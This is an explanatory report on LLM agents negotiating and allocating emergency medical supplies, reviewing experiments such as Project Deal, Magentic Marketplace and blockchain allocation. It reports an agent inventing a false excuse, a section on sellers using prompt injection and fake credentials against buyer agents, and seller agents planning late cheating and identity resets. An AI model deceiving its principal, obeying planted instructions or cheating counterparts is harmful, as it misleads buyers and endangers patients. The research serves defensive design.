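In the contract games, researchers gave each agent its principal's costs and values as numbers. A hospital manager who delegates a purchase rarely has such a list, so her agent has to learn what she wants before it can bargain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested both steps in two experiments where agents traded its employees' belongings.

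### Project Deal: a market without approvals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market among 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

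The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. The software called on agents at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language, without a set negotiating protocol. Nobody could intervene once trading had begun, and no agent asked the person it represented to approve a deal. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

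The same people had agents in four markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets would be carried out, and participants did not learn which market it was until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

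Some agents behaved oddly. One bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for the employee it represented to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up. The false excuse did no harm in an office, but an agent that made up a delivery date for oxygen in an emergency could harm patients.

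### What the stronger model was worth

People in the mixed markets were randomly assigned a model, so Anthropic could estimate how much the model mattered. The table's last column gives the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
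| Price as seller, same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer, same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

Items sold for about $20 on average, so the weaker model cost its user roughly 12% of the price when buying and 13% when selling. The gap was much larger for some items. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

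The models were assigned at random but the deals were not, so the price estimates are less certain than the count of deals. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of their advantage came from choosing whom to deal with rather than haggling, though this distinction doesn't matter to an owner who only wants a good price.

The gap also depends on the models and the goods. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from the Stanford research institute HAI, describes retail price negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than they did when the agents were equally capable. Second-hand goods have no list price, which probably leaves more room for a skilled negotiator. Masks had no settled price in the spring of 2020 either, so a small hospital with a cheap agent might overpay by more than 2% when buying from a distributor with a strong one.

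Stanford HAI also reports a case in which an agent negotiated a discount but still overspent. The buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent bought one for $900. An automatic check like the one for loss-making contracts would have stopped the payment.

Such a block is easier to build when offers have a fixed form. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which agents submit binding offers through one channel and write messages through another, so a program can read each offer without interpreting the conversation. They used it for a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale University featured what appears to be the same research in December 2026.

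The same simulator can teach bargaining to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. This could help a hospital that wants to run an agent on its own computers, but it could equally help the hospital's suppliers. A model that did well in last year's tests might therefore face much harder opponents this year.

### Why people with weaker agents were satisfied

People whose agents did worse don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

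Baronchelli (2026) explains in *Who governs the swarm?* that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. If the owner of the folding bike would have accepted $30, a sale at $38 looks like a success, and the owner has no reason to complain unless someone reveals that another agent could have got $65.

This explains well what would happen in an ordinary market, but it does not fully explain the survey. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before they answered, so they could have compared the prices. However, the four sets of results contained different items, and someone who got a book they really wanted might not care about losing $3 on a lamp.

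The survey was also too small to detect a modest difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus results for the preference to be statistically significant by the usual test. The fairness scale may have hidden a difference too. If its two ends stood for buyer and seller, an Opus agent's good purchases and good sales would move the average in opposite directions, keeping it closer to 4. The survey therefore doesn't prove that people felt no difference, but it does show that people can be highly satisfied despite a measurable loss.

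In an emergency, a survey would be even less informative. A manager whose agent found oxygen in time would probably be grateful even if the agent had paid twice the going rate, and she would have no second market to compare the deal with. She might also blame a good agent for a shortage that no negotiator could have prevented.

An agency could instead copy the part of Project Deal that did detect the gap by randomly assigning two models to routine purchases of the same products, then comparing prices, delivery times and failed deals. This need not take long, since Anthropic found a price gap of $3.64 using only 44 items that Opus had sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. But the result would apply only to routine suppliers, so the agency would still have to test how each model performs when several buyers want the last pallet.

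### Project Swap: trading on a five-minute chat

The agent that got its principal a duplicate snowboard apparently did not know what that person already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) examined this problem more closely. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books so that everyone could take home one they would enjoy.

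Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers judged the agents by comparing each agent's ranking with its person's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation. This is still not much better than guessing. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent gets about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by random guessing.

An agent with such a ranking can bargain perfectly and still leave the person it represents worse off. Each time it swaps a book for one it ranks higher, the chance that the person preferred the first book could be as high as 39%. The true risk is probably lower, because agents are likely to make most of their mistakes on books the person likes about equally.

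The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about what the participants wanted. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Better models negotiated better results, and the choice of model affected those results more than the instructions did.

Hospitals can give an agent better information than it would get from a chat about novels. Their stock systems record how many masks they have and how fast they use them. But a record of 5,000 masks may not show that half are a size few of the staff can wear. An agent with only that record might trade away masks it would keep if a nurse told it about the sizes. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore gain more from keeping such facts up to date than from paying for a stronger model, although nobody has tested this in a hospital.

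### How much instructions matter

Some people in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the gap shrank to about $1 and could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Asking prices seem to have mattered more than the tone people requested.

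This seems to conflict with the success of warm agents in MIT's large negotiation competition, mentioned earlier. For the competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The entrants practised on simple sales and received feedback before submitting a final version. Every agent then met every other in three negotiations, over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The chair sale was only about price. The other two involved several issues, so both sides could gain if each gave way on the issues that mattered less to it.

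The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions for warmth, from 0 to 100, and compared the scores with the results. Warm agents reached deals more often in both kinds of negotiation and made a better impression on the other side. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more for themselves. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more. Warm agents did well overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes the same trade-off in the later published version of the study.

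The two experiments differed in ways that could explain most of the disagreement.

| | Project Deal | MIT competition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini for every agent |
| Source of instructions | A short interview about wishes | Entrants trying to win |
| What researchers compared | Aggressive instructions with the rest | Degrees of warmth and dominance |
| If a negotiation failed | The agent could try other traders | No deal |

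Every agent in the MIT competition ran on the same model, so the competition could not test whether the model mattered more than the instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than OpenAI's other models in pilot tests, which would have made differences between prompts more visible. Project Deal had far fewer people, so it could have missed a real effect of the instructions. Aggressive instructions changed the chance of a sale by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the p-value of 0.43 implies a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

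The number of possible partners may matter most in an emergency. Suppose each deal creates a surplus of $100. A warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and keeps $45, while a cold one reaches a deal 60% of the time and keeps $60. These figures are invented but follow the pattern the MIT researchers found.

| | Average gain, one supplier | Average gain, up to three suppliers in turn | Chance of no deal with three |
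|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agent | $40.50 | $45 | 0.1% |
| Cold agent | $36 | $56 | 6.4% |

The warm agent earns more with one supplier, but the cold agent earns more with three because it can usually recover from a failed negotiation, as an aggressive trader in Project Deal could. Even with three suppliers, the cold agent leaves the buyer with nothing about one time in sixteen. That risk would be reasonable for office chairs, but a hospital that needs oxygen tonight should choose the warm agent whether it has one supplier or three.

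The evidence for warmth is also weaker than the number of negotiations suggests, because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes experiments to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of better instructions. Researchers would set warmth and dominance themselves, in small steps, and pair agents at every combination of levels.

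The researchers expect the best combination to depend on the kind of negotiation, the counterpart and perhaps the underlying model. They cite an earlier study in which anger won concessions, but only from counterparts with poor alternatives. If agents respond the same way, a hospital with only one possible supplier would be an easy target for a dominant agent. Unlike a friendly tone, a second supplier or reserve stock might protect the hospital from a bad price.

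### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Agents in Project Deal acted without approval, but most emergency agencies would probably want a person to check each offer. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested what such checks do to the result. They had 243 people play the chip-trading game from the earlier comparison of people and LLM agents, again in groups of three. Each person played three games, in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

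- *Adviser.* The AI recommends a move, and the person decides whether to use it.
- *Coach.* The person drafts a move, and the AI comments on it before the person commits.
- *Delegate.* The AI makes the move itself.

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed instructions, provided all three kinds of help. When it played without people, it did better than human traders. Everyone in a group had access to the same kind of help, and each person could privately decide on every turn whether to use it.

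The adviser was the favourite of 44% of participants, while only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet only the delegate significantly increased the group's total gain. The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own under all three arrangements. With the adviser and the coach, however, people changed or ignored many of the suggestions and returned to the more cautious trades they would have made alone, which Zhu and colleagues call the human filter.

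Many people who could use the delegate did not, so the average gain across all groups understates the benefit to those who did. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that individuals who delegated gained about one and a half times that average, although they call the evidence suggestive.

Players who acted without help also gained 21.6% more when others delegated. In Project Deal, by contrast, Haiku users lost money to stronger agents. The goods being traded probably explain the difference. When two people haggle over a bike, a higher price helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer. In the chip game, players valued each colour differently, so an agent that found a good exchange could help both sides. Hospitals with different shortages would be in a similar position when they swap supplies, but buying from a distributor would be more like haggling over the bike.

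### What the human filter means for emergency review

This experiment is weak evidence against human review because the game removed most of the reasons for having it. Each player's values were exact numbers, so a person reviewing a proposal had no facts to add. People reviewing real orders often have facts that the agent lacks. The man whose agent bought him a second snowboard would have rejected the purchase at once, and a nurse who knows that the masks do not fit could stop a trade that looks excellent in the stock system.

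The game also measured average gains, while review in an emergency is partly meant to prevent rare disasters. If an overly cautious reviewer loses $500 of surplus on each of 200 orders, the total loss is $100,000. But if the reviewer also stops one of those orders from wasting $150,000 on unusable ventilators, review saves $50,000 overall, even though the other 199 orders would have gone better without it. An experiment can't measure this benefit if nobody in it can make a catastrophic trade.

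However, the results suggest that human review can do harm. A reviewer who rejects an unfamiliar but useful exchange leaves supplies in the wrong hospital, and no one will record the patients who would have benefited. People's preference for the adviser is a poor guide to which arrangement to use, since they preferred it to the one that earned their groups more. Their preferences could also change when lives are at stake. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has separately studied willingness to delegate triage.

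Human review can be narrower than it was in the game, where people could rewrite any proposal. Software can check the budget and quantity, leaving a person to judge only what depends on local knowledge, such as whether the hospital can use the item and can spare what it is giving up. The reviewer would then have less opportunity to replace a good exchange with an overly cautious one.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest delegation with a veto window, in which the agent's decision takes effect unless a person objects within a set time. This would suit an order of gloves that the hospital can cancel or resell. It would be dangerous if the agent decided to send away the last spare ventilator, because the manager may be too busy to see the message. The agent should transfer that ventilator only after the manager approves.

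## False claims, planted instructions and what records can verify

A manager who approves her agent's purchases can reject masks that don't fit, but she cannot tell from a seller's quote whether the masks exist. Sellers can lie about their stock, their credentials or their competitors. An LLM agent that reads their messages may treat these lies as true, or follow an instruction hidden in the text.

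### A simulated market for meals and repairs

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which LLM agents acted for every customer and business. Customers wanted a meal from a Mexican restaurant or work by a building contractor, and each asked for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received their proposals and paid for one. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses.

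A purchase was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the right meal costs $20 on average. A customer who gets it for $18 gains $40 − $18 = $22, while one who pays $18 at a restaurant without the required seating loses $18. Hospital orders often work the same way, since a ventilator without a vital part is useless.

When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. As their list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A hospital's agent might therefore buy better when choosing among three suppliers that staff vetted before the emergency than among a hundred unknown brokers.

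### Which models believed the sellers

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put false material in their descriptions. Some of it was ordinary persuasion, such as made-up reviews and frightening rumours about competitors. Some businesses claimed awards and certificates they did not have. Others used prompt injection, either telling the buyer's agent to choose them or, in a stronger version, imitating an emergency warning against their competitors.

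| Buyer's model | Persuasion and fake credentials | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often all payments to the dishonest business |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake credentials and claims of popularity | Often all payments to the dishonest business |

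These scores are for 2025 models, and a hospital could now buy a much stronger one. But the two models in the last row are small enough for a clinic to run on its own computer if its internet connection fails.

A resistant model also doesn't protect the agents around it. Microsoft, whose researchers built the market, describes Sonnet 4.5 as nearly immune to these attacks. But after a later test of more than 100 agents on a live internal platform, Microsoft warned that one agent's reliability does not predict how a network of agents will behave. A hospital's agent might ignore a planted instruction but still act on a false report from another hospital's agent that obeyed the instruction.

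Praise can influence an agent's choice without any hidden instruction. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose software tools from public directories where providers write their own listings. Adding praise to a listing raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a checkable specification did no better. When praise appeared next to a numerical limit written in prose, the agents more often chose tools that could not do the job. A warning in the instructions changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

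A mask seller facing such an agent would gain as much from the words "trusted by leading hospitals" as from a genuine test certificate. As with the numbers-only contract offers, an agency could remove much of the advantage of such wording by showing its agent only a form with the price, quantity, certificate number and delivery date. The seller could still enter a false number, but a program can look up a certificate number.

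The agency could also measure how easily sellers influence its agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the effect of a marketing cue as the price premium it can offset. If an agent is as likely to buy a $5.00 mask with a badge as a $4.60 mask without one, the badge is worth 40 cents a mask to the seller. An official can compare that amount with other costs more easily than she can interpret a susceptibility score.

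### Taking the first offer

All the models that completed purchases in the market tended to accept the first proposal they received. Microsoft's research summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B did so every time in one set of tests, Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. The lowest rate in the paper is 60%, for GPT-4.1 with contractors, and in that case it chose the third proposal only 13% of the time.

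Bansal and colleagues conclude that a fast reply gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality, which seems to be more than the test can support. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases. In a companion test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical here, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. The figures are good evidence that agents rarely waited, but they don't show how much quality an agent would give up for speed.

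Newer models have done better in tests of a related bias, towards the option at the top of a list. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 hotel choices, each in two orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded enough to the hotels themselves for Kireyev to estimate their preferences, though some still leaned towards one position. *Advertising to Agents* found a much stronger bias in models that passed Kireyev's test. With identical listings, the first one's share was about 72 points higher. The results are compatible because order has most influence when the options are otherwise the same. These tests don't show whether newer models have become more patient, because an agent choosing from a list can see every option and doesn't have to decide whether to wait for another offer.

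Taking the first offer is sometimes right. Suppose a broker replies to a hospital within a minute and has a 60% chance of delivering usable masks. An established distributor has a 95% chance but needs 40 minutes to check its warehouse. If the hospital waits, the distributor may sell out first. The hospital can then return to the broker, who still has masks half the time. If p is the chance that the distributor sells out, waiting succeeds with a probability of

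0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × 0.60 × p

Waiting gives the hospital an 82% chance of usable masks when p is 20%, but only about 50% when p is 70%, in which case it should take the broker's offer. The two choices are equally good when p is about 54%, so an agent that always takes the first offer makes the right choice only when supplies are disappearing quickly.

The bias toward first offers does more damage when every buyer is in a hurry. In an ordinary week, a slow but honest distributor loses one order and gets the next, and a hospital that receives bad masks can reorder. In an emergency, dozens of agents send out requests in the same hour. If they all accept the first reply, a broker that answers without checking its stock collects more orders than it can fill while the distributor is still counting boxes. Sellers also learn that they lose sales by checking stock before they reply, so first offers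 become less reliable when buyers depend on them most.

A shared market could prevent this race by collecting offers for a fixed period, long enough for a seller to check its warehouse, and then showing them to each agent in random order. Every hospital would have to wait, so none would lose masks to a faster one by doing so. An official would still need a way to skip the wait for a hospital that will run out of oxygen within the hour.

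### A medical order on a blockchain

Some researchers want agents' deals to leave a record that nobody can alter, because comparing offers carefully does not help if all of them are false. A blockchain is a ledger with copies held by several organisations, so it is hard for any one of them to rewrite an entry secretly. It can also store smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when someone submits a transaction. *Resilient Multi-Agent Negotiation for Medical Supply Chains* (ALMutairi and Kim, 2025) proposes a system in which LLM agents for hospitals, distributors and manufacturers arrange the supply of scarce drugs and a smart contract enforces the result.

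An order for one drug would go through five steps. The quantities here are invented.

1. *Request.* A hospital wants to keep 500 doses. It has 120, and another 80 are on the way, so its agent orders 500 − (120 + 80) = 300. The agent sends the order to a distributor with a forecast of cases and a score for urgency.
2. *Collection.* The distributor's agent adds up the orders from its region and sends the total to the manufacturer, along with news of any disruption.
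3. *Allocation.* The manufacturer has 500 doses for three regions. It divides them by the severity of the epidemic in each, using the formula below.
4. *Enforcement.* The smart contract checks that the shares don't exceed the stock, that every region gets a minimum amount and that the shares are consistent with severity. It then records the allocation.
5. *Delivery.* The distributor passes the doses on to the hospital, which keeps any shortfall on its books as unmet demand.

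The formula gives region r this number of doses:

xᵣ = Q × exp(αSᵣ) / Σ exp(αS)

Q is the manufacturer's stock, Sᵣ is the region's severity score, and the sum covers all regions. A higher α shifts more of the stock to the worst-hit regions. If α is 2 and the severities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the regions get about 270, 148 and 81 doses. If the hospital is the only one in the first region, it gets 270 of the 300 it ordered.

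The agents in ALMutairi and Kim's system make no counteroffers, although ALMutairi and Kim call the process negotiation. Messages travel once from the hospital to the manufacturer and once back. At each stage the language model can call programs that forecast demand or calculate an order, and ordinary software corrects any decision that breaks a fixed limit. The system is therefore more like the relief formulas in Togo and Bangladesh than like bargaining.

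Hospitals could get more from the oxygen depot by inflating their orders, but that would not increase a region's share here because the formula does not include order size. A false severity score would increase it, for example if the second region reported 0.8 instead of 0.5.

| Region | True severity | Doses with true scores | Reported severity | Doses with the false score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
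| First | 0.8 | 270 | 0.8 | 217 |
| Second | 0.5 | 148 | 0.8 | 217 |
| Third | 0.2 | 81 | 0.2 | 65 |

The hospital in the first region loses 53 doses, but the allocation passes all the contract's checks because they compare the shares with the reported scores. The blockchain would then preserve the wrong allocation permanently.

### Three test runs without a shortage

ALMutairi and Kim tested the system on a simulated pandemic with three regions and three drugs. A standard epidemic model generated the cases, deliveries took an extra day, and disruptions had a 10% probability. They report a 30-day and a 90-day run with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a 30-day run with GPT-4o. Hospitals received everything they needed in all three runs.

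The drugs never ran short, so the allocation formula never had to leave anyone without treatment. The researchers also describe settings with more frequent disruptions and a quarter of the largest stock, but they give no figures for them. They don't compare the agents with any alternative either. A program that applied the same order and allocation formulas without a language model might also have scored 100%, and at lower cost.

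The blockchain ran on a test network on the researchers' own equipment, where transactions took an average of 15 to 17 milliseconds. The delay could be much longer in a real network of hospitals, suppliers and ministries, where many computers would have to reach agreement using connections that a disaster may have damaged.

The researchers had not yet implemented one safeguard in their design. The full records of stock and demand would be too large for the blockchain, so the plan was to keep them elsewhere and store a hash of each on the chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. Without the stored hashes, an auditor could confirm that a transaction took place, but could not use a hash to check whether anyone had since edited the figures behind it.

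No agent in ALMutairi and Kim's simulation lied, and the simulation itself supplied the daily case counts. They acknowledge that they left out hostile agents, misinformation and manipulation, and they plan to test harsher conditions. Their results therefore give no evidence on the problem that a tamper-proof record is supposed to solve.

### What a ledger can verify

If a disputed fact about a deal consists entirely of data, a good record can settle the dispute, but if it concerns goods or patients, someone has to check in person.

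| Question | What a record can establish | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Which digital key signed, and whom it belongs to | A thief may have used the key |
| What did they agree? | The exact terms and the time | The terms may be unwise |
| Did the allocation follow the rule? | Anyone can repeat the calculation | The inputs may be false |
| Do the masks exist? | That the seller said so | The warehouse may be empty |
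| Do they work? | That someone filed a certificate | The certificate may be forged or for another batch |
| Does the hospital need them? | That the hospital asked | It may have exaggerated, or asked for too little |

The first three rows are still valuable. For example, a log of each change would have let auditors check how FEMA's staff cleaned their request data in 2020. But even a flawless ledger record of FEMA's $55 million respirator contract would not have got the respirators delivered.

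An agency can get most of these benefits without a blockchain. Digital signatures and an ordinary database with regular outside copies would show who agreed to what. A blockchain is more useful when the parties don't trust any single organisation to hold the record, which might be true of states that had just been bidding against each other. But its openness would let suppliers and rivals read any reservation values that hospitals entered.

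The same limit applies to agents that rely on sensors. In *SORA-ATMAS*, Antuley, Siddiqui and colleagues describe a system for city disasters that scores weather, traffic and safety agents for risk and trust, logs their decisions on blockchains, and blocks or restricts agents with poor scores. They warn that a spoofed sensor could make a traffic agent detect congestion that isn't there and send vehicles into the path of ambulances. Their system permits rerouting only when validated weather data support it. Requiring a second source is more useful here than the log, because an attacker would have to fake both sources, while the log only helps investigators afterwards.

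### Making a false claim expensive

Buyers who cannot check a claim can still make lying unprofitable. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with buyers and sellers that all ran on GPT-4o. Sellers chose whether to make a high- or low-quality product and how to advertise it. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller good or bad. The platform fixed the prices, so a seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product, $1 on an honest low-quality one and $6 on a low-quality one sold as high quality. The deceived buyer lost $4.

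In some markets, sellers could also back a claim with a warrant by placing $8 in escrow. A buyer who suspected a lie could pay $1 to challenge the claim. If it was false, the buyer received the $8 and the seller lost $2 overall. If q is the chance that a buyer challenges a false claim, a lying seller earns $6 − $8q on average. This is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when q exceeds one quarter, so buyers don't need to check every delivery.

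With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were fakes. With both ratings and warrants, 14 of 462 (3%) were fakes. Both sides also gained more with warrants. Each average comes from only five runs with one model, but the difference is large.

The ratings failed in ways that matter for disasters. When Lei and colleagues questioned the sellers' agents about their plans, all of them intended to cheat near the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. A broker who enters the mask market for one month is in a similar position from the first day, because bad ratings have little time to hurt sales.

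Warrants were less effective in a price war. Sellers received messages about one of three crises. With warrants, fakes fell to none under rising platform fees and to one per run under financial distress, but there were still 8 in a price war, compared with about 10 under ratings alone. A shortage usually pushes prices up instead. If a worthless mask sells for twice as much, the gain from cheating rises and a deposit set before the emergency may be too small to deter it, so the deposit should rise with the price.

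Buyers in the game also learned the true quality immediately, whereas a hospital may need a laboratory to find out whether a respirator filters properly. The table compares the main remedies for a real purchase. The delays are estimates based on how each remedy works, since Lei and colleagues did not measure them.

| Remedy | What it can catch | Delay during the emergency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
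| Inspection before payment | Missing or faulty goods | Hours to days for travel and tests | Another buyer may take the goods meanwhile |
| Signed stock data | One pallet promised to two buyers, if all sellers use one register | Seconds, if the register already exists | A seller can sign a false count |
| Escrow | Sellers who won't risk money on their claims | Minutes to days to deposit the money | Small honest suppliers may lack the cash |
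| Legal penalties | Deliberate fraud, after the event | None before delivery, but months to enforce | The company may have vanished |
| Reputation | Sellers who have cheated before | Almost none | New sellers have no record |

The quick remedies in the table mostly depend on preparation. Before an emergency, an agency could collect deposits, verify identities and connect suppliers' stock systems, then let its agent buy only from those suppliers, up to a fixed amount. For a new seller, the agent could order a small first batch and release the rest of the money after an inspector has tested the goods. Some useful offers will come from sellers who haven't completed these steps, and an official would have to decide whether to take the risk. Even if escrow works perfectly, it only returns the money, and the hospital still won't have the masks on the day it needs them.

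False claims of need require different treatment, because a fine on a hospital would take money from its patients. Strategyproof allocation rules, under which lying brings no benefit, may help. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested LLM agents under rules that match people to places. One was the Boston mechanism, once used for school admissions. It fills each school first with the children who ranked it first, so families can gain by pretending to prefer a less popular school. The agents misreported their preferences thoroughly whenever it benefited them. Strategyproof rules worked even more reliably with LLM agents than with people.

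This is a good reason to prefer a strategyproof rule when agents submit the claims. But an agency that wants to allocate oxygen by need, rather than split it equally, must still check need independently, for example by reading the flow meter on a hospital's oxygen tank. The meter measures consumption, which may be lower than need if the hospital is already rationing.

### Checking agents against past incidents

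When nobody can inspect in time, past cases can show whether a claim is plausible. Tan, Kurfess and colleagues developed such a check for missing-person searches in *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support*. LLM agents predict a missing person's terrain and condition, and the check compares each prediction with the outcomes of about 12,000 past searches.

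In one example, an agent is 85% confident that a 72-year-old with dementia has gone into the mountains, but the patient is actually in flat terrain. Of 1,247 past cases involving people with dementia, only 8% ended in mountainous terrain. A check against these cases flags predictions with a historical rate below 15%, as well as those where the agent's confidence exceeds the historical rate by more than 40 percentage points. This prediction meets both criteria, so it is sent to a person for review.

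Tan and colleagues tested the check on batches of 200 predictions, using simulated agent outputs. Without the check, 51.6% of the predictions were correct. The check accepted 46.3% of all predictions, and 71.0% of those were correct. It rejected 9.9%, flagged 14.5% and sent the remaining 29.3% to people as too uncertain to accept. In a typical batch, a coordinator would accept about 93 predictions, of which 27 would be wrong. About 8 of the 20 rejected predictions would be right.

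The agents' own confidence was a poor substitute. It was mostly between 75% and 95% whether they were right or wrong, and accepting only predictions with at least 90% confidence gave an accuracy of 54%. But the researchers don't report the accuracy of the simplest alternative, ignoring the agents and always predicting the most common outcome for that type of person. In the past cases, 67% of people with dementia were in flat terrain, so always predicting "flat" for them would be right about two-thirds of the time. The check may have improved accuracy mainly by discarding predictions that disagreed with the table.

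This matters in a new kind of disaster. The test cases came from the same database as the table, so they resembled the past by design. If a type of person is missing from the table, the system asks for human review, which is safe but slow. The more dangerous case is a familiar type of person in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose a dam breaks, floods the plain and drives everyone uphill. An agent that reads the flood reports might correctly place the dementia patient in the hills, and the check would flag it. An agent that missed the reports and predicted flat ground would look more plausible.

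A check on supply orders would have the same weakness. In January 2020, an order for ten times a hospital's usual number of masks would have looked like fraud or a typing error, and an agent that automatically cut it to the historical average would have removed an early warning. The agent should quickly send an unusual request to a person, with the evidence for and against it, instead of refusing it.

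Some limits do not depend on past disasters. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning* (2025) applies two bounds to the decisions of LLM-supported rescue drones: a probabilistic one, like the check on missing people, and an analysis of resources. A drone without enough battery for the round trip to a hillside cannot search it, however unusual the flood. Likewise, software can safely block an agent that promises 500 doses from a stock of 300, provided someone has counted the stock.

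## Two agents dividing scarce hospital care

Software can stop a hospital from promising more beds than it has, but doctors still need a principle for deciding who goes without one, even if every claim is honest and every record correct. The usual principles conflict. In 2026, researchers gave opposing principles to pairs of LLM agents and had them argue over the same patients.

### Principles for scarce care

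Ethicists often sort the principles for dividing scarce treatment into four groups. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, take them from a 2009 review led by the bioethicist Govind Persad:

- *Favour the worst-off.* Treat the sickest patients first.
- *Treat people equally.* Hold a lottery, for example, or treat patients in order of arrival, which *Emergency department triage* links to the idea that every life has equal worth.
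- *Maximise the total benefit.* Save as many lives, or as many years of life, as possible.
- *Promote or reward social usefulness.* Vaccinate nurses early, for example, so that hospitals can stay open.

*Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that saving the most lives and saving the most years of life can require different choices. Suppose a hospital can save either two 80-year-olds with eight years left each or one 30-year-old with fifty. Treating the older patients saves more lives, but treating the younger one saves 50 years of life instead of 16.

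*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes equal treatment as a guardrail against letting sex, ethnicity or wealth decide who gets an organ. It also finds a person's social usefulness a poor reason to give them one. The two remaining aims, helping the worst-off and maximising total benefit, often conflict.

Doctors usually treat the sickest first, but in a crisis they may do the opposite. New York's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic gave priority to the patients whom a ventilator was most likely to save. After Hurricane Katrina cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, staff began the evacuation with patients who could walk and moved the critically ill last.

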